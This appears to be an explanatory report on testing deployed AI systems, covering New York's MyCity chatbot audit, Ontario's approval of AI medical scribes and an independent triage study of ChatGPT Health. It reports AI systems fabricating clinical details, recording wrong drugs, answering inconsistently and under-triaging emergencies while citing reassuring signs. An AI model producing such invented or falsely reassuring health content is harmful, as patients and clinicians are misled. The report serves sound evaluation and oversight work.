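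### The Comptroller's audit

The City Comptroller, New York's elected financial watchdog, published an audit of the whole MyCity programme on 30 December 2025 (New York City Comptroller, *Audit Report*, 2025). To test the chatbot, the auditors asked ordinary questions about city procedures, retried questions that the press had reported, made inappropriate requests, and used languages other than English. They also reviewed OTI's weekly reports.

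Most of the audit's examples show the chatbot refusing to answer or contradicting itself. When asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, it replied that it had no information and was limited to city government topics. When asked again, it gave a detailed answer. Small changes in wording, a very simple case of covariate shift, also affected its answers. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors pointed out that this might particularly affect people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

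One of OTI's reports examined 48 questions that the bot should have answered. The bot failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. The auditors do not explain how OTI chose the 48 questions, so 23 out of 48 is not an overall failure rate.

In its written response, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) printed with the audit, OTI put the bot's accuracy at 95–99% and said that the auditors had relied on isolated examples. The auditors replied that OTI had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked. Using the number of questions, they calculated an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. OTI had also left out of its calculation responses that it had marked as having "Room for Improvement".

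The auditors and OTI also disagreed about user feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative. OTI said that negative feedback came to about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly 50 out of 2,200. OTI's calculation counts users who left no rating as satisfied, and the auditors' covers only the small group who chose to respond. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because a user's rating may not depend on whether the answer was true.

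Checking every answer would have been a better measurement, and it was feasible. The bot handled 2,200 questions in two months, or about 36 a day. At five minutes per answer, a specialist would have needed about 180 hours to check them all, roughly half of one person's working time over the period. OTI did review responses weekly, but its August report recorded no inconsistent answers, while the auditors found some by asking the same question twice.

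The auditors recommended red-teaming, which means structured testing designed to expose the bot's flaws. OTI rejected this, saying it already did such testing. It also rejected the other six recommendations, which concerned MyCity more broadly, including its planning, contractors and website speed. More than two years after launch, OTI told the auditors that it had no plans to move the bot out of beta, although Adams had defended the errors as a stage on the way to a better product.

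### Cost and closure

The chatbot itself was fairly cheap, though officials could not give a price at the launch event. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000, and Entrepreneur's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* put the total slightly higher six months in. Its running costs are unclear. The $100 million figure in the Comptroller's audit covers all of MyCity, including a childcare portal that had received more than 120,000 applications and renewals by June 2025.

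Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable" and mentioned cutting it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He said it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had suggested the cut after seeing the reporting on the bot. By 4 February the city had replaced the bot with a notice that the beta test had ended.

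The city's broader oversight of AI has changed slowly. In 2023, state comptroller Tom DiNapoli found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in city agencies. A follow-up three years later found that the city had only partly adopted his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

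## Ontario's approved AI note-takers for doctors

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, tested AI note-takers for doctors before approving any. Clinicians found errors in the notes from all 20 products it later approved, but those errors hardly affected the products' scores. The fullest account is the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026). Ontario's testing is better documented than New York's, where auditors could not tell how well the city had tested its chatbot before launch.

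Since April 2025, doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and other health workers have been able to buy AI note-takers from Supply Ontario's list of approved vendors. They don't have to use the list, but an earlier incident showed the risk of using unapproved tools. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting where staff discussed patients, then automatically sent the notes to current and former employees.

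### What an AI scribe does

An AI scribe drafts a medical note from the audio of a consultation. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio and labels the speakers. A language model then rewrites the transcript under headings such as history, examination, assessment and plan, and the doctor edits and signs the draft. A vendor can adapt the model by prompting, fine-tuning or both. The details are usually proprietary, so outsiders have to judge a scribe by its output, as *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting in a Single Medical Group* points out.

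Both transcription and note-writing can go wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where the scribe transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Any doctor would notice that, but note-writing can produce more plausible mistakes. After a patient talked about their history of cancer, the same clinic's scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's draft note. This kind of error could happen even with a perfect transcript. Writing a note also means deciding what to leave out. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, treats this as a matter of judgement, whereas transcription only has to be faithful to what people said.

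### The test and its results

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes with no one from the province present and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

Of the 20 approved scribes, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine fabricated content. Some of their notes included "no masses found" or described the patient as anxious, although neither had come up in the recordings. Others added blood tests or a referral for therapy to the treatment plan. Seventeen scribes left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

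In an earlier qualifying stage, vendors only had to attest that their products met certain requirements, including generating comprehensive notes. All 20 vendors did so. The test was a rare chance to check such claims, and its results contradicted 17 of the 20.

### How the scoring worked

A vendor needed 371 of 530 points for approval, and no single criterion had a minimum score. The auditors' figures give the following breakdown.

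| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, including price and training | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
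| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth less than 4% of the 530 points available, while presence in Ontario, which included ownership, local partnerships and the location of the head office, was worth 30%. Vendors needed 371 points to pass. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and security would lose 123 points (20 + 10 + 93) and could still pass with 407. A vendor that scored zero for local presence would lose 159 points and could pass only by earning every other point.

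The average approved vendor would also have passed without its accuracy points, scoring 393 points, so the notes test could not have changed the outcome for a vendor with that score.

The location of a vendor's head office is no evidence about whether its scribe records the right drug, though a province can have good reasons to prefer local suppliers, which may be easier to hold to a contract. Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave them enough. That is not a good answer, because vendors had vouched for their own compliance with the mandatory requirements and no one had checked it. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future, which would probably make more difference than new weights. With a minimum of 15 out of 20 for accuracy, a vendor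 with the average score of 12 would have failed, however strong its local presence.

### What the vendors did not have to prove

The security evaluation also relied on trust. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied none of the outside audit reports or security certificates that the tender asked for, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessment. The rules allowed vendors to give a date for sending documents later, and all of them declared that they had the necessary paperwork. When a vendor did send an audit report, evaluators checked whether it was on time and listed any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They also took the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada.

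Vendors had to describe their processes for handling bias but did not have to supply bias test results. This is a serious gap because AI note-takers depend on speech recognition, and a note-taker that mishears certain accents will write worse notes for patients who have them.

Doctors who use AI scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on unverified claims was the most significant finding, ahead of the hallucinations that made headlines. They have a point, because a doctor can correct a wrong drug name but can't inspect a vendor's servers.

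Even the notes test depended on vendors' honesty. Each vendor signed a statement that its notes were unedited, but a vendor could have run a recording through its scribe several times and submitted the best note. A scribe that gets a drug wrong in 30% of runs would make that error in three independent runs in a row less than 3% of the time. The auditors did not report that any vendor picked its best run, and the number of errors in the submitted notes suggests that many did not. Still, the lack of a live demonstration could only have made the products look better than they were.

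### What two recordings can show

Testing two notes per product can reveal a fault but gives almost no information about how often it occurs. The 3/n rule for clean tests is an approximation for large n, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate after two clean notes has to be calculated exactly. Solving (1 − p)² = 0.05 gives p ≈ 78%, so a scribe with two perfect notes could still make errors in three out of four consultations. For a scribe with one bad note out of two, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 99%.

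Such a small test is also a poor way to choose between products. If one scribe makes a serious error in 10% of its notes and another in 30%, there is only a 41% chance that the worse scribe has an error in its two notes and the better one has none. About half the time, both have errors or neither does, so the test cannot distinguish them. In the remaining 9% of cases, the worse scribe looks better.

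The 40 notes from all 20 products are not independent trials, because every scribe processed the same two conversations. If an actor mumbled the name of a drug, a dozen scribes may have got the same word wrong. But if each scribe recorded a wrong drug in only one note in a hundred, fewer than one of the 20 vendors would be expected to make that error at least once in its two notes, and 12 did. Either these errors are common or the recordings were unusually hard, and telling which would take more recordings.

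Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *One note in three*. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other model calls then tried to refute each one. In 31% of the notes, at least one error survived this check. Some of the errors resembled the drug errors in Ontario. One scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an allergy tablet, and swapped a patient's ibuprofen for nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Fox and colleagues do not name the products, so it is unclear whether they are on Ontario's list.

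Two of the three scribes had errors in 40% and 42% of their notes, each with a margin of about eight percentage points either way, so even 142 consultations were too few to distinguish them. The rate also depended heavily on what counted as an error. Fox and colleagues had one model review a sample of 115 notes under two different instructions. When told to reject any suspected error that it could defensibly refute, the model found errors in 28% of the notes. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found errors in 97%. A scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used, and a buyer who wants to set a minimum score has to choose that standard first.

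Ontario could feasibly have run a larger test. Fox and colleagues took 57 of their consultations from a public collection in which real clinicians talk to actors playing patients. Running those through 20 scribes would produce 1,140 notes. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 190 hours, or about five weeks' work for one clinician. The test would also need some new recordings, because vendors may already have used the public ones to develop their products.

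### Errors in real clinics

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had arisen while the province was deciding whether to use the scribes. "That's not actually in operational use with doctors," he said, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He is right that the audit does not document an error in any real patient's record. But tests are meant to predict how products will perform in use, and the province approved the products that had made these errors. The audit describes no second test to see whether vendors had fixed them. The results concerned Shelley Spence, the auditor general, enough that she alerted her own doctor, who was using a scribe, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026).

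*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on notes from real consultations. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and details that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. About two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no problems, but 5.3% contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

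If the assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error of that kind. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the doctors were volunteers who rated their own notes and could only report errors they noticed.

These figures need to be compared with notes written by people, which also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes for the same visits. In a study summarised by UW Medicine, researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from five recorded visits. Raters who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each note scored the human notes higher for all five visits. Clinicians may take more care when writing notes for a study than they do between patients, so the gap may be smaller in daily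 practice.

### Do doctors catch the errors?

The main safeguard in Ontario is the doctor, who remains responsible for the note. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to review every draft. Doctors have just heard the conversation and know the medicine, so they are better placed to catch errors than the New York chatbot's users, who often had no way of recognising a wrong answer.

Review is less likely to catch an omission than an error that appears in the draft, such as a wrong drug, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. Omissions were the most common error at UC Davis, and Ontario's scribes most often left out mental-health details.

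Doctors correct a lot of what AI scribes write. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of their documentation. About half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant. Some 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. At UC Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, but the average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% had no edits. Doctors may still have read those notes, since most drafts needed no correction.

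None of these figures measures the share of errors that doctors catch. The closest direct test is a simulation of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 messages, four of which had faulty drafts. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics, yet 75% considered the drafts safe. Doctors would probably do better with notes of their own consultations, since they would have just spoken to the patients, but this is still a poor result for a safeguard that is supposed to catch nearly every error.

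At the UC Davis rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get roughly one draft a day with a potentially serious error. Even if the doctor caught nine out of ten, one would still enter the records about every two working weeks. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes an error that did get through. After agreeing to AI transcription, a patient found an invented claim of drug use in a medical letter.

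The auditors recommended that AI scribes make doctors confirm they have reviewed each note, a feature Supply Ontario had not required. The agency agreed to work with vendors to determine whether this is feasible for future purchases. A confirmation button would make responsibility clearer, but doctors can click it without reading the note. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how many notes doctors leave unedited or edit heavily, which could reveal a change in how carefully a clinic's doctors check them.

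### How much time scribes save

The case for accepting some errors is that scribes free doctors from typing. The cardiology clinic with the plant-care error also reported about 30% less documentation time per visit and said that eye contact with patients improved immediately. Larger studies have found smaller savings. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 332 doctors in which the average time spent on a note fell by 57 seconds, from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes, which saves 19 minutes over a day of 20 patients. The same review covers the trial in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), which randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. Doctors with a scribe used it in only about a third of visits. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* reports other research that found a gain equivalent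 to about half an extra patient visit a week and no significant reduction in after-hours work on records.

A doctor who spent one more minute checking each draft would lose the whole 57-second saving, so an organisation cannot count on the full saving and also assume that doctors will check more thoroughly than they do now. Doctors may still benefit from typing less and paying more attention to the patient.

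### England's rules and Canada's expansion

England made more of its safety requirements mandatory than Ontario did. According to the Ontario auditors, NHS England's April 2025 guidance directed hospitals and health professionals to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Vendors also had to meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy. Under that approach, having a local head office cannot compensate for a vendor's inaccurate notes.

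Registration is a weaker check than it may sound. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and manufacturers declare their own compliance for most devices in it. Assessing a product also cannot establish how well it will work in a particular department. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation of four scribes in Oxford's hospitals, where accuracy depended on the clinical workflow, not on which scribe was used.

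Canada is expanding its use of AI scribes. In a 2026 survey by Doctors Manitoba, the province's physicians' association, about 20% said they routinely used one, up from 6% two years earlier. The organisers of a national programme plan to give up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year licence, and they drew on Ontario's early work with approved vendors. A communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, describes the scribes' inaccuracies as a manageable risk if procurement is disciplined and there is human review. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, conclude that patients should refuse scribes.

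Ontario's original process did not meet the think tank's first condition. Supply Ontario has since added annual security reports to its current scribe contracts. Its commitments on minimum scores and bias tests, and its promise to consider live demonstrations, apply only to future purchases, not to the 20 products already on the list.

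## ChatGPT Health and the triage test published after its launch

ChatGPT Health answers patients directly, so doctors can't correct its responses first, as they can with an AI scribe's drafts. OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask about their health. Independent researchers started testing it two days later, and *Nature Medicine* published their results on 23 February. Their best-known finding was that 52% of ChatGPT Health's responses to emergencies recommended care that was not urgent enough.

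Triage means deciding how soon someone needs care and from whom. Many people now use chatbots for it, whether or not the makers intend this. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, cites a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41%, or about 13% of all adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

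### What OpenAI tested before launch

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians had worked with the company over two years and given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. OpenAI used this work to shape the model behind the product. It also evaluated the model on HealthBench, its own set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, where responses are scored using criteria written by physicians. Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's main themes.

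OpenAI had tested how the model handled urgent cases, but the launch announcement gave no results, so readers could not tell how often the model missed one. The announcement also described an evaluation of the model, not of the finished product, which added connected records and a separate memory.

OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", a phrase that matters under US rules on health software. But OpenAI also said in the same announcement that physicians had helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", so it is fair to test the product on urgency.

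OpenAI also released the product gradually, starting with users from a waitlist. It planned to open access to everyone within weeks but did not release the product to American adults generally until 23 July. A spokesperson said the company was limiting access while it worked on safety and reliability, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*. The independent results came out seven weeks after the launch but five months before the wide release. New York's chatbot went from the city's own testing to the public without a comparable period of limited access.

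### How the triage test worked

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history. The other added objective data, such as vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings. The resulting 60 vignettes, or short written cases, covered 21 clinical areas.

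Three physicians on the team then used clinical guidelines to independently assign each case one of four urgency levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Half of the cases had one correct level, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

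Each of the 60 vignettes appeared in 16 conditions, covering every combination of four factors: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), relatives or friends (playing down the symptoms or absent), and an obstacle to getting care (present or absent). Five team members collected the 960 responses between 9 and 11 January.

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, one of the four levels and a confidence score. ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the message and choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

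The results below are for the vignettes with one correct level. Under-triage means advice that is less urgent than it should be, and over-triage means advice that is more urgent.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
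| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the most and least urgent ones. It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses and over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128.

The errors on non-urgent cases were less serious. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the tool sent none of these patients to the emergency room and typically told them to make an appointment. Of the 83 responses, 31 concerned a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and a person with that symptom loses little by seeing a doctor. ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent cases in 34% of responses when it had objective data and 95% when it did not. People asking from home will often have no test results to give it.

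The confidence scores averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, within a given vignette, the scores did not predict which answers were correct.

### An asthma attack with the danger in plain view

One of the two emergencies was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had got only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with objective data, the patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, was 320 litres a minute, or 62% of the patient's personal best of 520. Blood oxygen was slightly low at 93–94%, and the carbon dioxide level was 46, just above the normal range of about 35 to 45.

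The carbon dioxide figure is the most worrying. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which removes carbon dioxide from the blood, so the level should be low. A raised level suggests the patient is tiring and can no longer move enough air. Together with the other readings, it points to approaching respiratory failure, which is why the guidelines recommend emergency care.

ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating" well. But it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and breathe without straining the neck muscles. In another condition, it wrote that the situation "is unstable and needs prompt treatment" and chose the same level. It under-triaged this version in 13 of 16 responses.

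The mistake was to treat the absence of late warning signs as reassurance. A patient who can't finish a sentence is already severely ill, and earlier signs matter because they allow the patient to get help before that point. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found similar reasoning in psychiatric cases. Chatbots often recognised that a person was deteriorating badly but chose a less urgent level because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not violent.

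A check of the individual facts in the asthma reply would have found little wrong, as with the New York chatbot's answer about tips. A grader who gave points for mentioning warning signs and advising medical care might also have given the reply a decent score.

The other emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes. Given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 responses. Given the laboratory results as well, it under-triaged the patient in 5 of 16. In one of these, it correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis but treated the patient's stable condition as reassuring. The difference suggests that test results may make the tool less careful, but one scenario can't establish this.

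### Reassuring relatives and missing crisis alerts

Comments from relatives or friends who played down the symptoms clearly affected ChatGPT Health's advice, but only in borderline cases. The advice differed from the baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with such a comment, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one. Under-triage did not rise in the vignettes with one correct triage level.

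The practical danger was smaller than these figures suggest. Of all 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 responses to borderline cases fell below the lowest level that the physicians considered safe. The comments mostly moved the advice from one acceptable answer to another. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out a meaningful effect.

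The results on suicide were more troubling. ChatGPT can show a banner that links to the 988 crisis line. In one vignette, about a patient who had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk, it appeared in none. They then wrote five more suicide scenarios, for a total of seven with two versions each. The banner appeared for only 4 of these 14 vignettes.

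Ramaswamy and colleagues described the pattern as inverted because the banner appeared more reliably for one patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. The full counts don't support that description well, since the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) for patients with a method and 25 of 128 (20%) for those without. The alerts had no visible relation to risk, which is still a problem in a safety feature. The counts cover only the banner, so a reply without one may still have urged the person to get help.

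### Two emergencies behind the headline

The 52% figure comes from 64 responses about only two patients. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the 16 conditions had barely changed the advice, so the study did not really amount to 960 separate tests.

ChatGPT Health also under-triaged the asthma patient far more often than the ketoacidosis patient, in 28 of 32 responses (88%) compared with 5 of 32 (16%). The overall figure averages the two, so a different second scenario would have changed it a lot.

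After the reviewers raised this, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies on 27 January: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding them to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, though OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests. Neither percentage estimates how often the tool fails in emergencies generally, because the researchers didn't choose the six conditions to match what people ask about. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, described the result more usefully, saying, "When there was a textbook medical emergency, ChatGPT got it right". It had trouble when the danger depended on how the illness would develop.

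A more informative test would include many more emergencies and fewer variants of each. By the 3/n rule, a tool would have to handle about 60 different emergencies without a failure to support a claim that it misses fewer than 5% of them. The team wrote 39 scenarios of all kinds in a few weeks, so a company with 260 physicians could write 60 emergency scenarios.

### Did the exam format cause the failures?

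OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company said people normally have a conversation in which they can add details and ask follow-up questions. The researchers, however, had argued that the true error rates were probably higher, because real patients give less complete information than a doctor's vignette does.

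Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined this dispute by giving the same 60 vignettes to six other models. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. They varied how the case was worded and whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer freely. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted each free answer to one of the four triage levels.

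| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Acceptable advice, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

If OpenAI's objection were right, natural messages and free answers should have produced better results, but that combination did worst in this experiment. An earlier version of the paper supported the objection, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that version's general claim after the experiment.

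The 50% isn't good evidence that the models were dangerous either. Every under-triaged free answer counted as "within 24–48 hours", but many had told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high, and the scale has no level for that advice. A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers considered 20 safe. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department when the vignette gave only symptoms.

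The answer format can greatly affect results in individual cases. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were correct in all 25 runs in both formats.

In this work, however, the six models sent the asthma patient with raised carbon dioxide to the emergency department in all 12 runs that used the original prompt and its forced choice. ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. The exam format alone therefore can't explain that failure. A weaker model is a likelier explanation, since the triage researchers logged the model behind the product as a small version of GPT-5.

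Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing the six models' 16.7% with a rate of 25% for ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in the basic condition, without the added comments or obstacles. That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look too good, because the basic condition happened to produce the only correct answer out of 16 for the asthma patient without test results. Since the conditions changed so little, all 16 answers together are a better guide.

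The same researchers also tested an instruction that told models to separate how serious an illness is from how soon it needs attention. Compared with the forced-letter results for the same patient messages, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant but fell from 81.7% to 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was a single run, but the drop of 15 percentage points gives developers good reason to retest a prompt when they move it to another model.

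### The later versions

OpenAI has replaced the model since the January test. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians compared 3,500 responses. The panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals than older models or physicians writing their own replies. This is evidence of improvement on the relevant problem, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and it did not test triage levels.

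OpenAI also said that the share of health responses with a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. However, a measure of factual problems would not detect a reply like the one about asthma, whose facts were mostly correct.

More than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The January test therefore examined a part of ChatGPT that even people with access used for a minority of their health conversations. Since July, users have been able to let ChatGPT draw on their health records in any conversation. Free users get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users get the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new test would have to cover both. OpenAI says physicians tested the July version extensively, but its announcement again gave no rate of missed emergencies.

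Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the triage test on the newer product. The nearest evidence comes from other chatbots. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 of them 112 psychiatric cases in spring 2026, and the chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of all the errors, 97% were towards more urgent care. The 5.5% rate is much better than the 52% in the earlier triage test, but the cases were different and ChatGPT Health was not among the chatbots.

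The January result is still good evidence that a product OpenAI had prepared for two years could repeatedly miss a serious asthma attack, but it provides little information about how often today's version misses emergencies. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by running the published vignettes on each new version and releasing the answers.

### Testing a model with its user

All of these tests gave the chatbot a well-organised account of the illness. In the psychiatric test, the typical message was 564 words long and contained every fact needed to judge the urgency, though few people in a crisis write such long and complete messages.

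A University of Oxford team led by Andrew Bean tested how ordinary people fare when they describe symptoms to a chatbot themselves. Their randomised study, also published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, involved 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

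Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either task.

The conversations help to explain the gap. Participants often left out important details, including in 16 of the 30 opening messages that the researchers examined. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, compared with 94.9% when tested alone. The share of participants who identified a relevant condition was lower again by about the same amount, because they often failed to pick the right one from the several that a chatbot had suggested. A better model could reduce the first drop by asking good questions, but reducing the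 second requires clearer answers, and only tests with people can show whether answers are clear.

The gap was smaller for the level of care, which is closer to triage. Even with all the facts, the models were right about the level of care only 56% of the time, so much of the problem lay with the models themselves.

These models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the percentages should not be applied to ChatGPT today. The participants were also imagining an illness. Someone who is actually ill can answer questions about how they feel, but may be frightened or confused, so it is hard to predict whether a user will make a chatbot's advice better or worse. For example, if the chatbot asks a diabetic patient to check their ketones, the result will help it reach the right answer, but a patient who ignores the request may stay at home with ketoacidosis.

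Some useful tests fall between sending a model a single message and running a full study with people. *CARE-Bench* reveals a patient's information in stages to check whether the advice changes as it should. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask its questions and get the same replies each time. Developers can run either kind of test automatically on every new version, but neither can detect when a user misunderstands the final advice.

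Finding that out requires recruiting a manageable number of people. Under the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference like the one between 56% and 44% takes roughly 270 people in each group. Time is the harder problem, because models are replaced quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, so a study of the first that took three months to recruit, run and analyse would have finished after the second had replaced it.

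## Safety before and after fine-tuning in 100 models

OpenAI built ChatGPT Health on its own model, so it could rerun every safety test on the finished product. An organisation that fine-tunes another developer's model often has only the safety results that developer published for the starting model. A 2026 comparison of 100 models found that those results poorly predict how the fine-tuned version behaves.

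### The first demonstration

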